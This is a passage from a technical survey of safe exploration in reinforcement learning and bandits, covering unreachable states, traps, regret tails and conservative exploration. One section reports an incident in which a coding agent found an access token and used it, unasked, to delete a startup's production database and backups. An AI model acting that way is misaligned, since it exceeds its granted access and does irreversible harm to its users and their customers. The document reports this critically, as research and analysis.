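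### States the learner cannot reach

An MDP can also fail to be communicating because the learner can never enter some of its states. Designers often define the state space as every combination of some variables, including combinations that never occur. In Taxi, a standard test problem in which a cab picks up a passenger and drops them off, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable, so the diameter is infinite even though nothing in the problem is dangerous.

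Optimistic algorithms like UCRL2 handle such states badly, because they assume that a state they have never visited pays the maximum reward and keep looking for a route to it. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) reports experiments in which this led to linear regret in Taxi. The paper also introduces an algorithm called TUCRL. Once the TUCRL learner has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times without reaching anywhere new, it plans as if that action could not lead to an unseen state. After a million steps of Taxi, which has six actions, the threshold is about 18 tries. It rises slowly with $t$, so the learner occasionally returns to neglected actions.

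With high probability, TUCRL's regret is at most of order

$$D^C\sqrt{\Gamma^C S^C A T},$$

up to logarithms and a term for the early steps. The superscript $C$ restricts each quantity to the states the learner can reach, and $\Gamma^C$ is the largest number of next states that any one action can lead to. The algorithm needs no advance knowledge of which states these are.

Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as efficient in "any finite Markov Decision Process", but the theorem requires that the learner be able to return to the starting state from every state it can reach. The two-drug problem fails this condition at the first dose. So the result handles unreachable states but does not cover problems where the learner can enter a state it cannot leave.

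They also proved that not knowing which states are reachable increases regret even when every action is harmless. In their example, one action in state $x$ always gives a reward of ½. The other gives no reward, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it moves the learner to state $y$, where every step gives a reward of 1. The learner doesn't know $\varepsilon$, which may be zero. If the move fails, the learner stays in $x$.

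Suppose the learner is efficient, meaning that for every positive $\varepsilon$ its regret falls below $T/6$ once $T$ exceeds about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a million steps, it must then handle $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, and to have a good chance of finding $y$ it must make on the order of a thousand attempts. If $y$ is unreachable, the learner sees the same string of failures, so it makes the same thousand attempts and loses about 500. In general, the loss grows like $\sqrt{T}$. With any other power of $1/\varepsilon$ in place of $1/\varepsilon^2$, the loss grows like some other power of $T$, which still outgrows a logarithm. An efficient learner therefore cannot have logarithmic regret here, although UCRL2 achieves it in communicating MDPs. As this predicts, TUCRL's regret curve in a three-state test is mostly flat, with jumps at longer and longer intervals as the learner checks again for a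 state it cannot reach.

A thousand futile attempts reduce the total reward by only 500 out of a possible 500,000, whereas one dose of the wrong drug eliminates all the reward that was still to come.

### Agents that have to try everything

Since sublinear regret is unattainable when there are traps, a natural response is to seek a much weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues examined one that requires only that the learner eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, and found that even this is dangerous.

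Their setting is very general. An environment is any rule with computable probabilities that produces an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. It may depend on the whole history, it never resets, and it may contain traps. Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that has happened before step $t$, and $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the discounted future reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after that history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu$ is the highest such value that any policy can attain. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

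$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over the steps so far goes to zero, even if the shortfall itself does not. Both definitions come from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter. In a two-armed bandit, the strong version requires the probability of choosing the better arm to approach 1. The weak version requires only that the share of rounds spent on the better arm approach 1, so the agent can keep exploring in occasional bursts forever.

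The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that the value never approaches 1, so the learner cannot reach a point after which its rewards stay near the maximum forever. It may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven", and it is mild for any environment resembling the real world.

The proof first shows that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the situation is standing at the edge of a cliff, and the agent jumps five times and never again. Now consider a second computable environment, identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent's experience so far fits both environments equally well. In the second, it would keep returning to the edge and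 passing up a value of 1, while No Heaven implies that its own value would stay below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. The agent would therefore not be asymptotically optimal there, and the definition requires optimality in every computable environment, so it has to jump a sixth time. The same reasoning applies after any finite number of jumps, so the agent must jump infinitely often.

Suppose an event $E$ remains accessible, meaning that in some recurring situation a fixed-length sequence of behaviour causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The agent executes that sequence infinitely often. The chance that $E$ has not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.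 If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's word for no longer having any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which include a version of Thompson sampling for general environments. Either the event happens, or the share of time the agent spends in situations where it could cause the event shrinks toward zero.

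Even rare exploration can be dangerous when mistakes can't be undone. UCB1 tries a bad arm less and less often but never stops, which adds little regret in an ordinary bandit problem. If each pull of that arm had a 1% chance of ending the run, UCB1 would eventually end it.

The theorem defines "incapacitated" broadly. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they compare this with psychiatric hospitals that take away patients' pens. But the theorem also counts an agent as incapacitated if an event becomes inaccessible because somebody has built a fence along the cliff. It also doesn't specify when a fatal attempt would happen, so an agent that runs for ten years might never make one.

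Its scope is also narrower than Cohen and colleagues state. They write that their results apply to every agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, but their own discussion contains a counterexample. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward, considers every computable environment and is still not asymptotically optimal, because it may stop exploring. They illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with even odds that the second action will never give a reward, and it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it on step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will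 never give a reward is at least 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent sticks with the first action.

This agent survives, but if the action would have started yielding reward on step 101, it forgoes half of the available reward forever. The doctor who never gives the drug incurs the same loss.

The other agents are doomed because they must become nearly optimal in every environment, including those where the next seemingly foolish action brings a huge reward. If the guarantee covered only environments in which bleach is never a cure, the learner would have no reason to drink it. Cohen and colleagues weaken the guarantee in a different way. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to eventually do at least as well as that mentor.

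They also argue that this simplifying assumption can do harm. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an environment without traps may fail catastrophically in an environment that has them, because it has no reason to avoid them.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restricted exploration to places from which the learner could probably return. Their learner has a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. A policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, when the learner is recalled at a random moment, there is a return policy that would bring it back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the belief and over chance events. (Here $\delta$ is the probability of success, not of failure as in regret bounds.) For the helicopter, this means being able to land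 safely whenever the experiment ends.

Small examples show that simpler definitions of safety fail. Banning dangerous states is not enough, because a safe policy and one that is certain to end in a trap can take the same action in the same state. Requiring that a way back exist in every MDP the learner considers possible is not enough either, because the route can differ between MDPs, and a learner that doesn't know which MDP it is in has to guess.

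Averaging the possible MDPs into a single one can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged MDP, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a learner that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, the learner has a one in two chance of never getting through.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists under the better definition is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every problem. Their proof translates 3SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a question about safe policies. In 3SAT, one assignment of true and false values has to satisfy many clauses at once, much as one return policy has to work across many possible MDPs.

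Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans in the averaged MDP but subtracts a penalty for every action whose outcome is uncertain, and they proved that the resulting estimate of the probability of return never exceeds the true probability. The learner first computes the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy that keeps this estimate above $\delta$. The method rejects some safe policies. In one test, it treated a 20% chance that a move would block the way back as a 40% chance, so the learner made the move only when $\delta$ was 0.6 or lower.

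The test environment was a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The learner could step down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares as it moved. A version of R-max without the safety condition got stuck in pits. On randomly generated grids, learners with the safety condition uncovered a larger share of the map, even though the condition only removes options.

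The second test used a height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. A simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it explored for 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured its success by how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
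| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so the restricted rover learned more than twice as much even at its most cautious setting. A rover that planned with the averaged MDP and no penalty did as badly as the unrestricted one, even at a nominal level of 0.98. But the restricted rover learned almost five times as much at a level of 0.70 as at 0.98, and at 1.0 it could not explore at all.

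These results come from one stretch of simulated terrain, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the algorithm's belief is. The algorithm also replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk can build up over a long expedition. The state in these tests is little more than a position on a map, so a rover that breaks an instrument by driving over it still counts as having come home if it returns to its starting square.

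### Backups as resets

The obvious defence of the standard theory is that engineers can build systems that reset. Fruit and colleagues note that Taxi, Atari games and other common test problems do start over. A simulated helicopter can crash ten thousand times, using only computing time. Software agents can run in sandboxes, isolated copies of a system where errors do no damage, and data can be restored from backups. If learners explore only under these conditions, the assumption that mistakes can be undone matches practice.

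The defence is convincing for training, but less so for AI agents that act on live systems. On April 24, 2026, for example, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and also erased the backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

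Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account, and it used the token to delete a database without being told to. A deletion made through Railway's dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted the data immediately, with no way to undo it, and made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure, and it recovered the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced the recovery on April 27, after first hearing that it was impossible.

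The agent was not running an exploration algorithm with a regret bound, so the case bears only on whether a mistake can be undone. PocketOS got its data back, but nobody involved could have been confident of that beforehand. Eleven days earlier another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), had deleted the wrong storage volume with the same call. That customer's post, *Postgress volume lost*, does not mention an AI agent, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Even though PocketOS recovered its data, the rental businesses bore the outage, and episodic regret has no term for that harm.

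Railway then changed the environment so that deletions through the programming interface take effect only after 48 hours and can be undone until then. Other actions still can't be undone. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad (2026), who had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS had received. docrocket-mad was told that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a storage volume but not of the data within one. In October 2026 a Swedish broadcaster, TV4, lost the finished edit of an entire season of a show when its backup system failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays claims that an AI agent was responsible, while TV4 blames "the human factor". The editors had to cut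 the season again from the raw footage.

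## What low expected regret conceals about rare large losses

A trap can make a single action ruinous. In an ordinary bandit, no single choice does much harm, but a learner can still lose a great deal by repeating a small mistake, and this adds little to expected regret if it happens rarely. In the trial of a million patients with success rates of 60% and 40%, an algorithm could reach the lowest achievable average regret, about 34, with a regret of 14 in nearly every run and 200,000, the largest possible, in one run out of 10,000.

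### As heavy a tail as the average allows

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including its constant. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling are two examples. For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, every such algorithm has

$$\mathbb{P}(R_T > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for losses $x$ from any small power of $T$ up to a fixed share of $T$. (The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio approaching 1, so the formula gives the rate of decline and not the exact probability.) A loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely.

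By Markov's inequality, the chance of losing more than $x$ is at most the average loss divided by $x$, because otherwise these losses alone would push the average higher. With an average of 34, the chance of losing more than 100,000 is at most 0.034%. For normal rewards, the chance of a large loss under optimized algorithms falls at nearly the same rate as this bound as $x$ grows, so the tail could hardly decline more slowly.

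Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. In a typical run, regret is close to the Lai–Robbins value, and a disaster that occurs in one run in 10,000 has about a 95% chance of not appearing in 500 simulations.

### How the learner abandons the best arm

Large regret usually starts with bad luck on the best arm. Suppose there are two arms whose rewards are normal with standard deviation 1. In round $t$, KL-UCB scores an arm played $n$ times by its average reward plus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. If the best arm's first reward is more than $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ below the other arm's mean, its score will probably stay below the other's for all $T$ rounds, and the learner will not play it again. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ is about 5.3 standard deviations. The chance of such a low first reward is about $1/T$, ignoring factors that change more slowly than any power of $T$.

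Overrating the worse arm is much less dangerous than underrating the better one. It causes as large a loss only if the worse arm gives unusually high rewards in a large share of all rounds, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with $T$. Fan and Glynn also proved that in runs with large regret, the worse arm's average reward is close to its true mean. In these runs, the learner has underestimated the better arm and almost stopped using it.

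Success-or-failure rewards give a lighter tail, because no result can be worse than a failure. In the million-patient trial, KL-UCB would neglect the better treatment throughout only if it failed for the first 27 patients who received it, which has probability $0.4^{27}$, or about one in 50 billion. The chance of losing more than $x$ in this trial falls like $x^{-1.8}$, where 1.8 is $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.6$. With success rates of 60% and 59%, the exponent is −1.03, close to the normal case, although the learner can then lose at most 10,000.

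*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that assume much less about the rewards. It gives the exact tail exponent when rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, and shows that the condition behind the $1/x$ law fails if the learner assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The general proof reverses the comparison behind the Lai–Robbins bound. Take two arms with means $\mu_1 > \mu_2$, and imagine a second bandit in which the first arm's mean is $z$, which is below $\mu_2$. Write $d(z,\mu)$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between rewards with means $z$ and $\mu$. In the imaginary bandit, an optimized algorithm plays the first arm only about $\ln T/d(z,\mu_2)$ times and gives nearly all other rounds to the second. The same results can occur in the real bandit, but each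 play of the first arm makes them less likely by a factor of about $e^{-d(z,\mu_1)}$. The real chance that nearly all rounds go to the worse arm is therefore at least about

$$e^{-d(z,\mu_1)\,\ln T/d(z,\mu_2)} = T^{-d(z,\mu_1)/d(z,\mu_2)}.$$

The ratio in the exponent is always above 1. For normal rewards it is $\big((\mu_1-z)/(\mu_2-z)\big)^2$, which approaches 1 as $z$ falls and so gives the $1/T$. For success-or-failure rewards, $z$ cannot go below 0, which gives the 1.8.

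The algorithm's efficiency causes the rare large losses. It tests an arm that looks inferior as rarely as the Lai–Robbins bound allows, so a good arm that starts badly gets no more tests than a bad one.

### Squared losses and wrong assumptions about noise

A designer who especially dislikes large losses might minimize the average of squared regret. A loss of size $T$ with probability $1/T$ adds only 1 to the average regret but adds $T$ to the average square. Fan and Glynn proved that when the $1/x$ law holds, the average of $R_T^{1+\delta}$ grows roughly as fast as $T^\delta$ or faster, for every positive $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the average square grows about in proportion to $T$, even though average regret grows only like $\ln T$.

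The heavy tail also means that even a small error in the designer's assumptions can make expected regret grow faster than logarithmically. KL-UCB for normal rewards needs their variance as an input. If the designer enters $\sigma^2$ and the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$, the chance of losing more than $x$ falls like $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, this chance falls like $1/\sqrt{x}$, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while $\ln T$ is about 14.

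Fan and Glynn stress that even the slightest underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow as a power of $T$. This is true in the limit but can take a very long time to matter. If the true variance is 10% higher than assumed, the power is $T^{0.09}$, which overtakes $\ln T$ only after about $5\times10^{17}$ rounds, ignoring constants.

Correlated rewards are a more realistic worry. Suppose a treatment works for 80% of patients overall, but for 50% of those treated just after a failure and 87.5% of those treated just after a success, perhaps because neighbouring patients come from the same ward. If the second treatment is ten percentage points worse, this correlation changes the tail exponent from −1.34 to −0.58. Expected regret is then no longer logarithmic, even though every reward is still a success or a failure, as the designer assumed.

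### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. They replace $\ln t$ in KL-UCB's score with $(1+b)\ln t$, where the designer picks $b>0$. The chance of losing more than $x$ then falls at least about as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$, and expected regret is $1+b$ times as high. With $b=1$, average regret in the million-patient trial rises from 34 to 68. For normal rewards, the chance of losing a fixed share of a million rounds falls from the order of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$. Regret also stays logarithmic if the true variance is up to $1+b$ times the assumed one. Fan and Glynn proved that any algorithm with this tail on every problem in the class must use inferior arms at least $1+b$ times as often as the Lai–Robbins minimum.

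UCB1 already has such a margin. For rewards between 0 and 1, its bonus is almost exactly what this remedy gives with $b=3$ when applied to KL-UCB for normal rewards with variance ¼. In the trial its regret eventually grows as about $10\ln T$, four times the minimum, so UCB1 is worse than KL-UCB if judged by expected regret alone. But its chance of a large loss falls at least about as fast as $x^{-4}$.

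A stronger guarantee would make the chance of losing a fixed share of $T$ fall like $e^{-CT^\beta}$ for some positive $\beta$, which is faster than any power of $T$. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) calls this a light tail and proves that no consistent policy has one. A policy is consistent, in the Lai–Robbins sense, if its regret on every fixed problem grows more slowly than any power of $T$. Such a policy plays an apparently inferior arm fewer than $T^\beta$ times, however small $\beta$ is, and the chance that the best arm looks bad over so few plays is too large for a light tail.

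The minimax rate doesn't require consistency, so they gave up consistency and kept the rate. One version of their policy uses successive elimination, which plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. The usual width of the interval on each side is $\sigma\sqrt{\eta\ln T/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\eta$ is a constant. They use

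$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\,T\ln T}}{n}$$

instead, which is much wider at first and shrinks faster. With two arms, worst-case expected regret is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, and the chance of losing a fixed share of $T$ falls like $e^{-c\sqrt{T}}$. No policy with worst-case regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ can make it fall at a faster rate.

On easy problems, the wider intervals add a lot of regret. In the million-patient trial, with $\sigma=½$ and $\eta=4$, the usual intervals eliminate the worse treatment after about 1,400 uses, for a regret of about 280. The wider ones need about 37,000 uses, for a regret of about 7,400. With them, the theorem bounds the chance of losing more than 100,000 below $10^{-33}$, but for KL-UCB that chance was already only a few in 100 billion, so the improvement does not justify about 7,000 more failed treatments. The wider intervals are easier to justify if the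 noise may be much larger than the designer assumed, because the new policy's expected regret still grows at about the $\sqrt{T}$ rate when $\sigma$ is set too small, whereas that of a standard policy can become almost linear.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) works out the intermediate trade-offs between expected regret and the chance of a large loss. If a designer accepts expected regret of order $T^\beta$ over $T$ rounds on each fixed problem, the chance of a large loss can fall like $e^{-T^\beta}$, up to constants and logarithms, but no faster. For a million rounds and $\beta=1/4$, $T^\beta$ is about 32 and $e^{-32}$ is about $10^{-14}$. The learner has to know $T$ in advance to achieve this rate. Otherwise, the chance of losing more than $x$ falls only like $e^{-x^\beta}$.

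The designer can also aim for a target reward instead of the best arm. According to *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024), if some arm meets the target and only shortfalls from it count as loss, the learner's loss can have both a constant expectation and a light tail.

### Regret tails in Markov decision processes

High-probability bounds for algorithms like UCBVI usually hold at one chosen failure probability. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) instead bounds the probability of losses of every size above a baseline, for a version of UCBVI and for optimistic Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without estimating transition probabilities.

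Khodadadian and Moharrami's algorithms replace the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a power $K^\alpha$ of the number of episodes, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. As losses grow past the baseline, the bound on their probability first falls like the tail of a normal distribution and then levels off at about $e^{-K^\alpha}$. The bound on expected regret grows like $K^\alpha$ instead of logarithmically. This is the same tradeoff as in bandits, but they proved only upper bounds, so the increase in expected regret may be larger than necessary.

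They also assume that every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least a fixed gap. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a gap of 0.1, $\alpha=½$, and the remaining constant in the bonus set to 1, the baseline exceeds the largest possible loss until about $10^{14}$ episodes.

### Why more exploration does not prevent irreversible errors

In all these results, a large loss is the sum of many small ones, and the learner could stop adding to it at any time by returning to the better arm. More exploration makes large losses of this kind less likely, but it can make a single irreversible error more likely.

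Suppose each use of the worse treatment also has a one in a thousand chance of ending the trial permanently. KL-UCB uses that treatment about 170 times in a million patients, which would end the trial with probability 16%. Doubling the exploration would raise this to 29%. The light-tailed policy needs 37,000 uses, so the trial would almost certainly end early.

### Unlucky patients and unlucky trials

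Risk-averse bandit problems change the definition of the best arm. Some rank arms by mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. Others use conditional value at risk, the average outcome in the worst cases, which make up a chosen share of all cases. Suppose one treatment adds five years of life for everyone, while another adds twelve years for half the patients and none for the rest. The second has the higher mean, six years against five, but its average among the worst-off half is zero, so conditional value at risk for that half favors the first.

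Risk criteria such as conditional value at risk protect patients who have unusually bad outcomes within a trial. A learner that ranks treatments this way could still abandon the best one after a bad start, and a light regret tail would make such trials rare.

Neither approach measures whether a particular patient would have done better on the other treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines the harm rate as the share of people for whom the chosen action gives a worse outcome than a reference action would have. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter. The paper's method subtracts from each outcome a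 penalty proportional to the estimated harm rate, then learns a policy in the usual way.

Nobody observes the same patient's outcome under both an old treatment and a new one. If the new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 40%, the new one might harm nobody, or it might fail all of the 40% whom the old one would have cured. If the two outcomes are independent, it harms 16%. Even unlimited trial data on success rates could not show which of these is true. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation between the two outcomes and recommend repeating the analysis with several values for it.

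They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With an assumed correlation of zero, a moderate penalty lowered the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to 12.2% and the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.32. Their formula makes the harm rate depend on the correlation, but they report the same 26.8% for the unpenalized policy at every correlation they tried, so it is unclear how much the assumption matters. The method also learns from existing records, so it does not protect the patients whose treatment produced the data.

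## Exploring from a known safe policy or region

Most of the algorithms so far start without knowing whether any action is acceptable. A hospital, however, usually has a standard treatment with a known success rate, and it may know a range of doses that patients tolerate. A learner can use the known treatment to offset any losses from its experiments, or it can start inside the known range and extend it step by step.

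### Exploration on a budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that lives off its website. It would like to try new designs, but it can't afford to be more than 10% behind the revenue of its current design at any moment. The current design is the baseline policy, one known in advance to be acceptable though perhaps not the best. Write $\mu_0$ for the baseline's mean reward and $\mu_{I_s}$ for the mean reward of the arm the learner plays in round $s$. The constraint is

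$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every } t \leq T,$$

and the company's $\alpha$ is 0.1. It applies to mean rewards, so a run of bad luck does not violate it.

The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget. Every round of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and every round of an arm that earns less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

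1. It picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does.
2. It works out what the budget would be after playing that arm. For this it credits the alternatives, in past rounds and in this one, with only the lower confidence bounds on their means.
3. If the result is zero or more, it plays the arm. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

At first the lower bounds are zero, so the learner counts exploratory plays as earning nothing. With $\alpha=0.1$ it plays the baseline nine times and explores in round 10, because nine baseline rounds earn $9\mu_0$, which is 90% of $10\mu_0$. It explores again in round 20, and 100 rounds allow 10 exploratory plays. With the simplest of Wu and colleagues' confidence bounds and a failure probability of 5%, a single new treatment that works 60% of the time still has a lower bound of zero after 90 plays, which take 900 rounds.

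With probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round, and with $K$ alternatives its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{KT} + \frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the usual minimax rate, so the second is the cost of the constraint. With ten alternatives, a baseline mean of 0.5 and $\alpha=0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it adds 200 to a regret of about 3,200 over a million rounds. With $\alpha=0.01$ it adds 2,000. It vanishes if the baseline is the best arm, since playing the baseline then loses nothing.

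A simpler method is to play only the baseline until the budget covers the most UCB could lose, and then run UCB without further checks. In the same example, the method plays the baseline for about 63,000 rounds before it first explores, and its worst-case regret is the usual rate multiplied by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20.

Wu and colleagues proved that every algorithm incurs the added regret on some problem, even if the constraint has to hold only in the final round. A rough calculation shows why. Over $T$ rounds, the learner may lose at most $\alpha\mu_0T$ relative to the baseline. If the alternatives are worse than the baseline by $\Delta$, the learner can play them about $\alpha\mu_0T/\Delta$ times, but it needs about $K/\Delta^2$ plays to find out whether one of them is instead better by $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is just under $K/(\alpha\mu_0T)$, the learner reaches the limit on its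 losses before it can find out. If it misses a better arm as a result, its regret is $T\Delta$, or about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

In practice, Conservative UCB is more cautious than the constraint requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version given its true budget, and its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. The real algorithm's regret was much higher, so most of the difference came from its pessimistic estimates. Their algorithm estimates past performance from the total reward received, which is less uncertain than a sum of separate lower bounds. When the most optimistic arm fails the budget test, it plays the most promising arm that passes. They also showed that regret falls when the constraint applies only at periodic checks, because the learner can recover from a bad stretch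 before the next one.

### When the feedback is a comparison

The budget test relies on an estimate of the learner's total reward so far. Often the only feedback is which of two options a person preferred, as when companies fine-tune language models on human choices between two answers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, proved that an earlier conservative algorithm's budget test can lead to linear regret with this kind of feedback. A comparison reveals only the difference between two options, so the learner may never learn how good either one is, and a pessimistic estimate of its total reward may never improve.

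They therefore score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between options. The better option of each displayed pair counts towards the constraint. When the budget runs out, the algorithm pairs the baseline with whichever promising option will be most informative, because comparing the baseline with itself would give the learner no information.

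Deb and colleagues ran simulations with 50 options per round, 10,000 rounds and $\alpha=0.05$, so the learner's total score had to stay above 0.95 times the baseline's. Averaged over 50 runs, an unconstrained algorithm's score fell to 0.839 times the baseline's and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm never fell below 0.991, and its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's. Always showing the baseline gave 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret. In a second test, with more complicated preferences and $\alpha=0.02$, the conservative algorithm's regret rose to 2.69 times the unconstrained algorithm's.

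The theorem does not cover these safety ratios, which are experimental results. In the first test, Deb and colleagues shrank the confidence bounds to a twentieth of their theoretical width, a setting they chose using separate simulations. The constraint also ignores the worse option of each pair, so the algorithm could show a user one poor answer in every round without violating it.

### When the baseline can no longer help

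Going back to the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit, but it may not in an MDP. Suppose the baseline is to give nothing to the patient with a single untested drug, who earns ½ per day untreated. After nine untreated days, the bandit test with $\alpha=0.1$ would allow the drug on day 10, since even if that day earned nothing, the total would be 4.5, which is 90% of the baseline's 5. If the drug is a poison, the baseline earns nothing from then on. By day 20 the total is still 4.5, but the constraint requires 9.

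*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) gave the first analysis of this problem. Its constraint compares the expected total reward of the policies the learner has followed, starting from the initial state, with the expected total under the baseline from the same start. The constraint uses expected rewards because even the best policy could violate a constraint on the rewards actually received through bad luck. It uses totals rather than long-run averages because a learner could satisfy a constraint on those averages and still earn very little in the meantime.

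CUCRL2 adds a budget test to UCRL2. At the start of each phase, it computes UCRL2's optimistic policy and the lowest reward per step that this policy could earn in any plausible MDP. It subtracts an allowance for the phase's starting state and follows the policy only if the budget would still be positive at the end of the phase. The test requires a bound on the phase's length, so each phase can be at most one step longer than the one before.

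The regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, but the learner may have to follow the baseline for about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, compared with a logarithmic number in a bandit. In a simulated stock-control problem, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every $\alpha$ tested, while UCRL2 often violated it early on.

CUCRL2 does not solve the problem of the poisoned patient, because Garcelon and colleagues assume that the learner eventually gets from any state to any other under *every* policy, however bad. UCRL2 requires only that some policy does so for each pair of states. CUCRL2's regret bound depends on the longest average time to get from one state to another under the worst policy, which is usually much larger than the diameter. Whether this dependence is avoidable is an open question. The problem is much easier with resets, because each episode starts in the same state and the learner can always return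 to the baseline. A conservative version of UCBVI needs the baseline for only a logarithmic number of episodes.

### Limits on the total, on each episode and on each action

Any cumulative budget lets the learner save up permitted losses and take them all at once. If the standard treatment works for 40% of patients and $\alpha$ is 0.1, treating 1,000 patients with it builds a budget of 40 lost successes. The learner could then give the next 111 patients a treatment that never works.

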